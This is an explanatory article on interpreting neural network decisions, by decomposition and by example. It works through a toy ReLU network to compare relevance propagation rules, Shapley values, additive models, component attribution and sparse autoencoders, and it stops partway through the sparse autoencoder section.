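# Explaining neural network decisions by decomposition and by example

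## What it means to explain a network by its parts or by examples

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through a long series of simple calculations. Training on data determines the numbers in those calculations, and a large network has so many that nobody can work out why a photograph got its label just by reading them. Explainable AI research tries to find the reason. Two of its oldest strategies are to split the network or its computation into parts simple enough to understand, and to show people examples related to the case they want explained.

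Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "goldfinch" and a birdwatcher wants to know why. One explanation by parts might be that the pixels around the bird's red face contributed most of the score for "goldfinch". Another might be that one component of the network (any part into which a method splits it) tends to be active on yellow wing bars and was strongly active on this photograph. An explanation by example shows other photographs alongside this one, such as the five closest to it in the training data, all of goldfinches.

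*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) sorts such photographs by their relation to the query, the input whose output needs explaining. A similar example is a stored case close to the query. A counterfactual example is also close, but the network gives it another label, such as siskin, so it shows roughly where the decision flips. A prototype is a typical goldfinch. An influential example is a training photograph whose removal would noticeably change the model's output. These photographs might look much alike, but the birdwatcher can conclude different things from each kind, so they explain very little without captions identifying which kind they are.

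The two strategies also depend on each other. To label a component "yellow wing bar," someone has to look at the photographs that activate it and notice what they share. Finding the closest examples requires choosing a distance measure, which is often computed from numbers inside the network.

### How a network computes an output

*Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) describes the feedforward network, the basic type from which most larger networks are built. It consists of units, or neurons, arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input, the last delivers the output, and the ones between are hidden layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. The activations of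 a layer, written in order, form a vector.

One of the most popular activation functions is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. It leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(5) = 5 and ReLU(−5) = 0. That is enough to write down a complete network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = 2·h1 − h2

The weights into h1 are 1 and 1, those into h2 are 1 and −1, the weights into the output are 2 and −1, and every bias is zero. When x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, h1 is ReLU(3 + 1) = 4 and h2 is ReLU(3 − 1) = 2, so the hidden layer's activation vector is (4, 2). The output is 2·4 − 2 = 6.

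ReLU changes nothing in this calculation because both sums are positive. If x2 were larger than x1, the second sum would be negative, so ReLU would set h2 to zero and the second neuron would contribute nothing to the output. This on-off behaviour makes networks hard to explain. Without it, the two layers would reduce to a single weighted sum of x1 and x2, and the two coefficients would be enough to explain the output.

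A bird classifier works the same way on a larger scale. Its inputs are the brightness values of pixels, its output layer has one unit per species, and the network labels the image with the highest-scoring species.

The weights of the toy network above are hand-picked, but a real network gets its weights from training. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers. The usual loss is squared error for numerical outputs and cross-entropy for labels. For the input (3, 1), the network gives 6. If the correct output were 5, the squared error would be (6 − 5)² = 1.

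The next step in training is to calculate how the loss would change if each weight moved a little. The result is the gradient, a list of slopes, one per weight. Raising the output weight from 2 by a small amount raises y by four times that amount, since h1 = 4, and the slope of the squared error at this point is 8. Gradient descent moves the weight a small step against the slope, for instance by 0.01 × 8, from 2 to 1.92. The output falls to 1.92·4 − 2 = 5.68 and the squared error to about 0.46. In practice, all the weights move at once, over many examples and steps, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes the slopes by working backwards from the output. The same calculus gives slopes with respect to the inputs, such as how much the goldfinch score would rise if one pixel were slightly brighter. Several explanation methods start from these input slopes.

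### One decision or the whole model, afterwards or by design

A local explanation covers a single decision, such as why a network labelled a particular photograph a goldfinch, while a global explanation covers how the network tells finches apart in general. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) links each kind to its own thread of research. Once large networks became common, much of the work on them aimed at local explanations. Mechanistic interpretability aims at global ones by studying the mechanisms that let a network handle whole classes of problems, including inputs that were not in its training data.

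Neither answer can replace the other. A breakdown of one goldfinch score may not hold for the next photograph, where different neurons are active. A catalogue of everything the network can detect does not show which of those things mattered for a particular score.

A post-hoc explanation is produced from a finished model without changing it. Alternatively, a model can be designed so that its workings serve as the explanation. In a small decision tree, for example, the sequence of questions that leads to a result is the reason for it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) similarly distinguishes transparency, meaning some understanding of how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, meaning anything else one can learn from the model. He considers post-hoc methods attractive because they don't reduce predictive performance.

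Lipton doubts that any family of models is inherently transparent. The strictest test he considers is whether a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The toy network above passes easily. A very deep decision tree or a linear model with a huge number of inputs fails, and a compact neural network may come closer to passing than either.

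Explanations by parts and by examples can each be post-hoc or built into the network. A researcher can split up the score of a trained classifier, or train one whose parts are readable from the start. Similarly, a researcher can look for similar photographs after the network has classified an input, or build a network that chooses its label by comparing the input with prototypes. Because this comparison is part of the computation, the explanation describes a step the network actually uses, but it doesn't establish which features of the input the comparison responds to.

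### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation may be convincing but wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper about systems that process language, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

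In the paper's example, a second model learns from justifications that people wrote, then writes one for each of the first model's decisions. For the birdwatcher's photograph, it would write something like "red face, yellow wing bar", because people describe goldfinches that way. It could write the same sentence if the classifier had relied on the thistles in the background, because nothing in its training ties the sentence to the classifier's computation. The paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since people can attach legal consequences to it.

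*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility for its own sake as an ethical issue. An explanation can be persuasive even if the model was wrong or the explanation is unfaithful. Lipton makes a similar point about admissions officials, who have often used "leadership" or "originality" to explain decisions that were in fact racial or gender discrimination. A method tuned to satisfy its audience could produce similarly misleading explanations, whether or not anyone intends it.

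Examples can also be persuasive without explaining the network. A row of real goldfinch photographs is persuasive partly because the photographs are real. But if the method selected them by measuring distance on raw pixels, the network had no part in the selection. As Poché and colleagues point out, the row then describes the dataset, not the model.

Researchers can inspect every weight and activation in a network, but they have no independent account of the decision, at a level a person could use, to check whether an explanation is faithful. They rely instead on indirect tests, such as switching off a component that supposedly mattered (an ablation) and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes such tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different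 aspects of faithfulness. Their results can vary across tasks and models, and the thesis describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

### From rule extraction to the present terms

Both strategies are older than deep learning. El Mekkaoui and colleagues date the first method for extracting rules from a neural network to 1988, and found a significant number of papers from the 1990s. Researchers aimed to turn a trained network into if-then statements. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, for example, Towell and Shavlik worked with networks that incorporated rules about the subject area, and tried to extract rules that an expert could follow.

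The classification that lasted comes from *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995), which sorts methods by how much of the network's internal structure they use. A decompositional method derives rules for each hidden and output unit and then combines them. For example, a unit might have three yes-or-no inputs, "red face", "yellow wing bar" and "webbed feet", with weights 3, 2 and −4, and switch on when the weighted sum exceeds 2.5. A red face is enough to switch it on unless webbed feet are also present, and a wing bar alone is not enough. The rule for this unit is therefore IF red face AND NOT webbed feet THEN on. The method then chains the rules for all the units together until they run from the inputs to the final label.

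This very literal form of decomposition assumes that each unit is more or less on or off, but a ReLU unit can have an activation of 2 or 4. The search can also become very large, since twenty yes-or-no inputs already allow more than a million combinations.

A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box. It collects the network's outputs for many inputs and learns rules that reproduce them. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) credits this approach to Craven and Shavlik in 1994. Andrews and colleagues also had an "eclectic" class for methods that mix approaches. The usual measure of the learned rules is fidelity, which is how often they match the network's predictions, whether or not those predictions are correct. High fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness, because two quite different computations can give the same outputs.

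In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun observed that single hidden units typically do not stand for clear logical entities, so he extracted rules from the network as a whole. This was a deeper objection to explaining a network unit by unit, because if he was right, a method could describe every unit correctly and still produce nothing a person would recognise as a reason. Work on rule extraction declined after the 1990s, possibly because interest in neural networks also declined, as El Mekkaoui and colleagues suggest.

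Explanation by example took shape at the end of that decade. Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999), in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, proposed using the trained model to measure the distance between cases. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, describe how this worked for a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. The system took a new patient's hidden-layer activation vector, computed its straight-line distance to the vector of every patient in the training set, and picked out the nearest. Two patients counted as similar if the hidden layer gave them similar activations, even if their charts looked different. The 1999 paper gave no detailed results and no trials with users, so it introduced the idea without showing that it was useful. A Korean group arrived at a related design at about the same time, pairing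 a network with a system that retrieves past cases (Keane and Kenny's term is "twin systems"), but later reviews mostly cite Caruana.

Nugent and Cunningham (2005) compared the two traditions in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*. They argued that rules extracted from a complicated model have to leave things out to stay readable. They cited Domingos (1998), who found that a readable substitute for a model that pools the answers of many smaller models kept only 60% of the improvement from pooling. A past case, by contrast, has the same simple form however complicated the model is, and its truth is usually not in dispute.

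That argument is partly right, but explaining by example moves the complexity into the choice of which case to show. Nugent and Cunningham concede that a similarity measure can contain a lot of domain knowledge, and that a novice may not see why the retrieved case is relevant. Their remedy borrows from decomposition. They fit a simple linear model to the black box's behaviour around the query and use it to estimate how much each input matters there, then choose the case based on those estimates.

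Lipton's 2016 paper gave both ideas the names that many later authors use. Decomposability means that each part of a model (each input, parameter and calculation) has an intuitive explanation. Lipton warns against accepting such explanations too quickly. In a linear model that predicts flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weakened immunity, so the weight is misleading when read alone. Explanation by example, which he credits to Caruana and colleagues, means reporting which other cases are most similar according to the model. For example, a tumour may be classified as malignant because its activations are close to those of other malignant tumours.

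Researchers have since returned to decomposition with larger ambitions. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering a network as breaking it into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and then testing those hypotheses. Thrun's difficulty recurs in the first step. Single neurons in modern networks often respond to several kinds of input, so one neuron might be active on wing bars and also on something unrelated to birds. Attention heads, the units in language models that move information between words, have the same problem. Because the parts that engineers built often do not make sense to a reader, a method of decomposition has to find better ones before anyone can interpret them.

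## Splitting one prediction into a sum of contributions

A network's inputs are usually easy to interpret even when its neurons aren't, because each pixel has a place in the photograph and each word has a place in the sentence. Several methods therefore divide one output score among the inputs without interpreting the neurons. The shares add up to the score. If a network gives a photograph a score of 6 for "goldfinch", each pixel gets a positive or negative number, and the numbers add up to 6. These numbers can be shown as colours over the photograph to form a heatmap.

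### Passing the score back through the layers

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known of these methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP first runs the network as usual to get all the activations, then works backwards from the output, whose relevance is its score. A rule divides that relevance among the units in the layer below, then divides each of those units' relevance among the units that feed it, and so on down to the inputs. A unit that feeds several others gets a share from each, and its relevance is the total. If no relevance is lost at any step, the relevances in each layer sum to the output score.

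The size of each share depends on the rule. Write z_ij for what unit i contributes to unit j (i's activation times the weight between them) and z_j for the sum of everything that arrives at j. The basic rule divides j's relevance, R_j, in proportion to the contributions:

R(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

Relevance passes back through an activation function such as ReLU unchanged.

The toy network above gives y = 6 for the input (3, 1), with hidden activations of 4 and 2. The first hidden neuron contributes 2·4 = 8 to the output and the second contributes −2, so their relevances are 8 and −2. The first neuron received 3 from x1 and 1 from x2, so x1 gets three quarters of the 8, which is 6, and x2 gets the remaining 2. The second neuron received 3 from x1 and −1 from x2, which sum to 2, so its relevance of −2 splits into (3/2)·(−2) = −3 for x1 and (−1/2)·(−2) = 1 for x2. In total, x1 gets 6 − 3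 = 3 and x2 gets 2 + 1 = 3.

The basic rule misbehaves when large contributions nearly cancel. If a unit with relevance 1 receives 100 and −99.9, the sum is 0.1 and the shares come out as 1,000 and −999. The epsilon rule prevents this by adding a small positive number ε to the denominator:

R(i←j) = z_ij / (z_j + ε) · R_j

When z_j is negative, the rule subtracts ε instead. With ε = 1, the shares shrink to about 91 and −91, but they sum to 0.09 instead of 1 because the stabiliser absorbs the rest. On the toy network, the same unusually large ε assigns 2.4 to x1 and about 1.94 to x2, so more than a quarter of the score is lost. Biases absorb relevance in a similar way.

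The positive-only rule leaves out every negative contribution:

R(i←j) = (z_ij⁺ / Σ_k z_kj⁺) · R_j

Here z⁺ equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise. In the toy network, only the first hidden neuron adds to the output, so it is assigned all 6. It received 3 from x1 and 1 from x2, so x1 gets 4.5 and x2 gets 1.5. This rule belongs to a family of rules that weight positive and negative contributions separately. According to *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a version that also counts negative contributions worked well on the image network CaffeNet, while the positive-only version was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

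So x1 matters either as much as x2 or three times as much, and the contributions sum to 6 either way. Bach and colleagues warned that a decomposition can add up to the score without being unique or meaningful. In their counterexample, a rule splits the score among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions. Every input then gets the same sign as the score, even those that lowered it.

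Switching inputs off does not show which rule is right. Setting x1 to zero lowers y from 6 to 2, a drop of 4, and setting x2 to zero lowers it to 3, a drop of 3. These drops match neither rule. They sum to 7 because x1 alone produces 3, x2 alone produces 2, and the remaining unit of output appears only when both inputs are present, so both drops count it. In a sum with one term per input, that unit must be assigned to x1, x2 or both. The basic rule in effect assigns it all to x2. The positive-only rule's result doesn't correspond to any way of sharing the unit, since it gives x2 less than x2 produces alone.

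Even this check involves a choice, because a value of zero does not always mean that a feature is absent. A pixel with value zero may be black, and a black pixel can show part of a goldfinch's feathers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of additive explanations to unstated choices like this, such as which baseline to use or how to alter the input.

LRP heatmaps can still be informative. Bach and colleagues trained a network that read handwritten digits with 98.25% accuracy. For images of a 2, the heatmap for the label "6" was positive on the lower part of the digit, which resembles a 6, and negative on the upper arc, which a 6 doesn't have. For an older type of image classifier, heatmaps for the label "cat" were also positive on wood and plaster with a fur-like texture. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) later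 grouped heatmaps to look for faulty strategies like this one.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues defined LRP by constraints and left the choice of rule open. Montavon and colleagues proposed a way to derive the rules from calculus in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015). A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value and slopes at a nearby reference point:

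f(x) ≈ f(r) + Σ_i s_i · (x_i − r_i)

Here r is the reference point and s_i is the slope of f at r with respect to input i. If r is a root point, so f(r) = 0, the score becomes a sum with one term per input. This is hard to do for a whole network at once because a suitable root point may be difficult to find and the slopes of deep networks are noisy. Deep Taylor decomposition instead makes a separate expansion for each neuron and chains the results from output to input.

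A neuron has many root points, and they lead to different rules. The toy network's second hidden neuron computes x1 − x2, which is 2 at (3, 1) and zero at its root points, where the inputs are equal. The root point at the origin gives shares of 3 and −1, as in the basic rule. Lowering only the input with a positive weight leads to the root point (1, 1) and shares of 2 and 0, as in the positive-only rule. The nearest root point, (2, 2), gives shares of 1 and 1. All three pairs sum to 2, so the calculus still leaves a choice, now of root point instead of rule.

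Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that the theory is too loose to justify anything. They prove that if the root points stay fixed while the input varies slightly, the result takes essentially the same form as gradient × input. This much simpler method multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to it. In the toy network those slopes are 1 and 3, so gradient × input gives 3 and 3. The basic rule always agrees with gradient × input in plain ReLU networks without biases. If the root points move with the input, their movement enters the formula, and a suitable choice of them can produce any explanation.

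Sixt and Landgraf also found that the rules break an assumption of the expansion, which is valid only when the root point lies in the same linear region as the input. In a ReLU network, this region is roughly the area where the same neurons stay switched on. They tested four rules on a small untrained network with 1,000 random inputs, and every rule produced some root points outside the input's region.

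Sixt and Landgraf contrast deep Taylor decomposition with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. It is the only method that satisfies four stated axioms. It adds the inputs in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. In the toy network, x1 adds 3 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, while x2 adds 2 or 3. The averages are 3.5 and 2.5, so the shared unit's contribution is split evenly between the two inputs. This is a third answer for the same score, but the axioms define what it means. Deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable axioms. Sixt and Landgraf quote later advice from LRP's developers to ask the user what kind of explanation is most understandable, which means choosing a rule for its plausibility.

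### Heatmaps that ignore the later layers

If a heatmap explains why a network chose one label, the heatmap for a different label should look different. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) showed in *When Explanations Lie* that heatmaps often fail this test. They applied the positive-only rule to an image network called VGG-16, and the heatmaps of one photograph for the labels "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

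The toy network shows how this can happen. Under the positive-only rule, any relevance that reaches the first hidden neuron splits 75:25 between x1 and x2, and any relevance that reaches the second goes entirely to x1. So x1 gets between 75% and 100% of the total, whatever the output weights are. In a deeper network, each extra layer mixes these splits in non-negative proportions, which narrows the range further. In matrix terms, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix. After enough layers, practically one pattern is left. The last layers can change only its overall strength, and that difference disappears when software rescales the heatmap for display. The basic rule does not have this problem because it allows negative relevance, which can prevent the narrowing.

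Sixt and colleagues tested a small six-layer network, VGG-16 and the deeper ResNet-50 on 200 images. They compared heatmaps for the correct label with heatmaps for a random one, using a similarity measure on which identical images score 1. The affected methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The results were similar when they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, starting from the last layer. Among the tested methods that replace the gradient with their own relevance rule, only DeepLIFT passed. It measures differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance affect each other.

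A common remedy applies the basic rule to the final fully connected layers and, in the earlier layers, keeps rules that favour positive contributions. On VGG-16, this made the heatmaps change when the weights were randomised, but the later layers could only brighten or dim coarse regions. The remedy didn't solve the problem on ResNet-50. Sixt and colleagues suggest that researchers missed the failure partly because standard test photographs contain a single kind of object, so researchers rarely have a reason to compute a heatmap for a second label.

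Several of LRP's original developers replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), which objects to randomising weights as a test of explanations. Noise in heatmaps lowers the usual similarity measure, so random speckle passes the test easily, and this favours gradient methods, whose heatmaps are noisy. Randomising the top layers also leaves the computation in the lower layers unchanged. If those lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no weights above them can make the grass relevant, so a faithful heatmap should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of images in order of relevance, several LRP variants predicted the change in the output clearly better than gradient methods did.

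This is a good argument against ranking methods by the randomisation test alone. It is less convincing about the cat and the spaniel, where the weights weren't randomised and the heatmap still didn't distinguish two outputs of the same trained network.

Another defence came from a 2022 test by Arras and colleagues on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with questions about the objects in them. The positive-only heatmaps highlighted the object each question was about, so the researchers suggested that the problem might be confined to very deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf trained a similar model and compared 1,000 heatmaps. The highlighted area moved when they changed the question, but the heatmap looked the same when they asked for an explanation of a wrong answer. In this model, information about the question joins the image information before the final layers, so it can affect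 the heatmap even if the final layers have no influence on it. The heatmap can therefore highlight the right object without reflecting how the model chose its answer.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets these heatmaps more charitably, as representations of the input information that a network uses in its decision, not scores for the inputs. Under this interpretation, we can no longer claim that each pixel's number is its share of the output.

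### Phrases, and language models

One number per word is also a poor fit for language, because a phrase can have an effect that none of its words has alone. For example, "not good" is negative even though "good" is positive. Murdoch and colleagues introduced contextual decomposition in *Beyond Word Importance* (2018) to capture such effects in LSTMs, which are networks that read a sentence word by word and carry along a vector called the hidden state.

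The user picks a phrase, and at each word the method writes the hidden state as β + γ. The vector β holds what comes from the phrase, and γ holds everything else, including interactions between the phrase and the other words. The output layer takes a weighted sum of the hidden state, so it gives β and γ separate scores, and the score of β is the phrase's contribution. Comparing the score of "not good" with those of "not" and "good" shows how the two words interact. On two sentiment datasets, the method's word scores compared favourably with those of earlier methods, and it could also identify phrases of differing sentiment.

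The split is only approximate. An LSTM combines words non-linearly, and contextual decomposition uses Shapley-style averaging to turn each non-linear step into a sum. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) notes that this averaging usually introduces little error, but that dividing credit between the phrase and its interactions is another source of error. The shared unit in the toy network raised the same problem of dividing credit.

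Most current language models are transformers, which pose a different problem for LRP. An attention head multiplies each word's value vector by an attention weight, and both depend on the input. LRP's basic rules divide up sums and don't cover such products. Earlier versions of LRP treated the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance went to the value vectors and none to the calculation of the weights.

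*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi et al., 2024) proposed splitting the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. The half that goes to the attention weights then passes back through softmax, the function that turns raw scores into positive weights that sum to 1. AttnLRP uses gradient × input for this step, which doesn't conserve relevance. If four words all have raw scores of zero, softmax still gives each a weight of 0.25, so part of the output doesn't come from any input. The paper reported that the method was more faithful than the alternatives on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers.

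*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports a more detailed comparison. Two of the five authors also worked on AttnLRP. The researchers used subject-verb agreement, where grammar indicates which word should matter. In "the birds near the feeder are", for example, the plural verb depends on "birds". They took the difference between the model's scores for the plural and singular verb, divided it among the words, and checked whether the subject received the most relevance. The dataset had 29,000 samples of real text, and they scored only the cases in which the model chose the right verb.

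The comparison also includes ALTI-Logit, which splits the output score among the layers and then divides only the attention layers' contributions among the words. The table gives the share of cases in which the subject was among the two tokens (words or pieces of words) with the highest relevance. "Gradient" uses only the size of the slopes.

| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient | Gradient × input | Random |
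|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | – | 0.688 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.292 | 0.080 |
| BERT-large | – | 0.560 | 0.641 | 0.555 | 0.212 | 0.080 |
| GPT2-small | 0.867 | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.592 | 0.262 | 0.277 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.579 | 0.321 | 0.277 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.283 | 0.365 | 0.241 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.614 | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.275 | 0.377 | 0.241 |

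AttnLRP clearly performs best on Llama but comes last of the three decomposition methods on GPT2. Arras and colleagues can't yet explain the reversal, since the two models have mostly similar parts. These results therefore don't show which method to trust on a new model.

LRP also scores much higher than gradient × input, although Arras and colleagues prove that LRP on a transformer is itself a form of gradient × input, computed after changing how gradients pass through a few non-linear parts of the network. On GPT2-small, those changes raise the score from chance level to 0.738.

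The decomposition methods did worse on two other measures. In the best case, only about 41% of the positive relevance fell on the subject. When Arras and colleagues used the sign of the relevance to predict whether a token belonged to the subject, the methods scored between 0.23 and 0.45, worse than random guessing at 0.50. They conclude that the sign is the wrong thing to test. They may be right, but Bach and colleagues originally interpreted positive relevance as evidence for the output and negative relevance as evidence against it.

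The benchmark also assumes that a model which picks the right verb used the subject to do so. If the model instead used another plural word nearby, a faithful explanation would score badly. The test is much stricter than asking people whether a heatmap looks sensible, but it still measures how well an explanation agrees with grammar rather than with the model's computation.

### Models that are already sums

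Another option is to build a model whose output is a sum from the start. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, train a separate small network for each input and add up the results:

y = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn)

Each term depends on one input, so a reader can plot it as a curve. A model of flu risk might have one curve for age and another for vaccination, and a person's score is the sum of the curves' heights at that person's values. This explanation needs no relevance rule because the model itself computes the score by adding these terms. Lipton's warning still applies, because a curve may change shape when the model gains or loses a related input.

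In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, these models were more accurate than logistic regression and shallow decision trees, and about as accurate as the best existing additive models. They are also easier to combine and extend, because each term is a neural network.

However, such a model can't represent interactions between inputs. It can't even reproduce the toy network, which outputs 0 at (0, 0), 3 at (3, 0) and 2 at (0, 1). Any sum of separate terms that matches those values must give 5 at (3, 1), but the toy network gives 6. Adding a term that depends on both inputs solves this, and a reader can still plot that term as a surface.

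Terms that use only one or two inputs can't capture every pattern. Suppose an output is 1 when an odd number of three switches are on and 0 otherwise. If all settings are equally common, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 even when any two switches are known, so a sum of these terms can do no better than always predicting 0.5. Images are similar, because a single pixel is almost useless for telling whether a photograph shows a goldfinch. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels has more than 300,000 pairs of pixels, and a shape depends on many pixels at once. Additive models are therefore best suited to tables with a modest number of meaningful columns.

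### Dividing the score among internal parts

The terms of a sum can also stand for parts of the network instead of inputs. Shah, Ilyas and Madry call this component attribution in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024). It aims to predict how switching off each component would change a given output. In the toy network at (3, 1), switching off the first hidden neuron lowers y from 6 to −2, and switching off the second raises it to 8. Their attributions are therefore 8 and −2, which sum to 6.

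The sum is exact here because both neurons feed directly into the output. When components sit in different layers, removing one changes what the others receive, so their separate effects no longer add up. A large network has too many combinations to test them all, so a practical alternative is to ablate many random groups of components, record the outputs and fit one number per component. The numbers are chosen so that adding them up predicts the effect of a new ablation as closely as possible.

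Researchers can check a component attribution directly by ablating the component and comparing the result with the prediction. Shah, Ilyas and Madry used a method called COAR to estimate attributions for several kinds of model and task, then used the attributions in five experiments to edit models without further training. For example, if a component is estimated to push the output towards a wrong label, switching it off should help to correct the label. A successful edit is better evidence than a convincing heatmap, but the result still depends on how the component is switched off, because replacing an activation with zero and replacing it with its average can have different effects. A component's attribution also measures only the size of its effect on the goldfinch score, not whether it responds to wing bars or to thistles.

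## Splitting a layer's activations into features

Knowing how much each neuron added to the goldfinch score is not enough to explain the score, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Most recent work therefore looks for a layer's parts among directions in its activation space instead of treating each neuron as a part.

### Why single neurons are poor units

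The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which is that a layer can represent more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons. A feature here is a direction in the layer's activations that stands for one property of the input.

Suppose a layer with two neurons represents three features:

wing bar = (1, 0)

red face = (−0.5, 0.87)

webbed feet = (−0.5, −0.87)

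The directions each have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart. Like the vectors that a transformer passes from layer to layer, this layer's activations don't go through a ReLU, so they can be negative. A photograph with a wing bar and a red face produces the sum of those two directions, (0.5, 0.87).

Identifying the features in the photograph requires both neurons' activations. The first neuron's activation of 0.5 is not enough, because a wing bar with webbed feet would also give 0.5. The second neuron's activation is not enough either, because that neuron doesn't respond to wing bars at all.

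This sharing works only if few features are active at once. If all three are active, they cancel to (0, 0), which is also the activation for a photograph with none of them. All three are rarely active together, because very few birds have both a goldfinch's face and a duck's feet.

Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how close two directions are. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. Any two of the three features above have a cosine similarity of −0.5. In a larger layer with 2,304 neurons, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so the layer can fit a great many features with little overlap.

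Principal component analysis, a much older method, also looks for directions instead of neurons. It finds the direction along which the activation vectors for many inputs vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Two neurons allow only two perpendicular directions, so this method can't return three features. If the three features here are equally common and appear one at a time, it can't even identify a unique pair of directions, because the activations vary equally in all directions and every perpendicular pair fits equally well.

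Non-negative matrix factorization starts from a table of activations with one row per input and one column per neuron. It approximates this table as the product of two smaller tables without negative numbers, one listing the parts and the other how much of each part an input contains. Because parts can only add up and never cancel, they are often easier to interpret than principal components. The method needs non-negative activations, and researchers normally use it to find fewer parts than there are neurons. Sharkey and colleagues give this limit on the number of parts as a key reason such methods have fallen behind.

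### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find more directions than there are neurons. It is a small network with two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer vector z, with one entry for each learned feature, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one learned feature, and the matching entry of z is that feature's activation. The columns together form a dictionary, which may have 32 times as many entries as the layer has neurons. Nobody specifies the features in advance. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss with two terms:

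L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ_j |z_j|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the feature activations weighted by λ. Without this penalty, a dictionary this large could reconstruct the same vector in infinitely many ways.

Suppose the dictionary already holds the three bird features, the encoder uses the same directions as its weights, and all biases are zero. For a wing bar alone, the encoder's sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so z = (1, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is perfect. For (0.5, 0.87), the sums are about 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so z = (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has the right two features but at half their strength.

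No choice of weights gets both cases exactly right. The wing bar's entry would have to stay at 1 whether or not a red face or webbed feet were also present, so its weights would have to give zero for both of those directions. In two dimensions, only weights of zero do that. Features in a large layer interfere with each other less, but the encoder's output is usually still an approximation.

The sparsity penalty also introduces error by shrinking the SAE's activations. If one feature has a true strength of 1 and the SAE gives it an activation of z, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the activation is 0.9 instead of 1. Training must also hold the length of the decoder's directions fixed, because doubling a direction's length and halving its activation would halve the sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction.

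### Merged, absorbed and split features

Minimising this loss doesn't guarantee the right features. Describing (0.5, 0.87) as a wing bar plus a red face takes two features with an activation of 1 each, so the sparsity penalty is 2. A fourth dictionary direction at (0.5, 0.87), also of length 1, can rebuild the vector alone with an activation of 1, which lowers the penalty to 1. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the loss is lower with the merged feature, even though this layer represents only three features by construction. The reduction is largest for properties that often occur together, such as a goldfinch's wing bar and red face.

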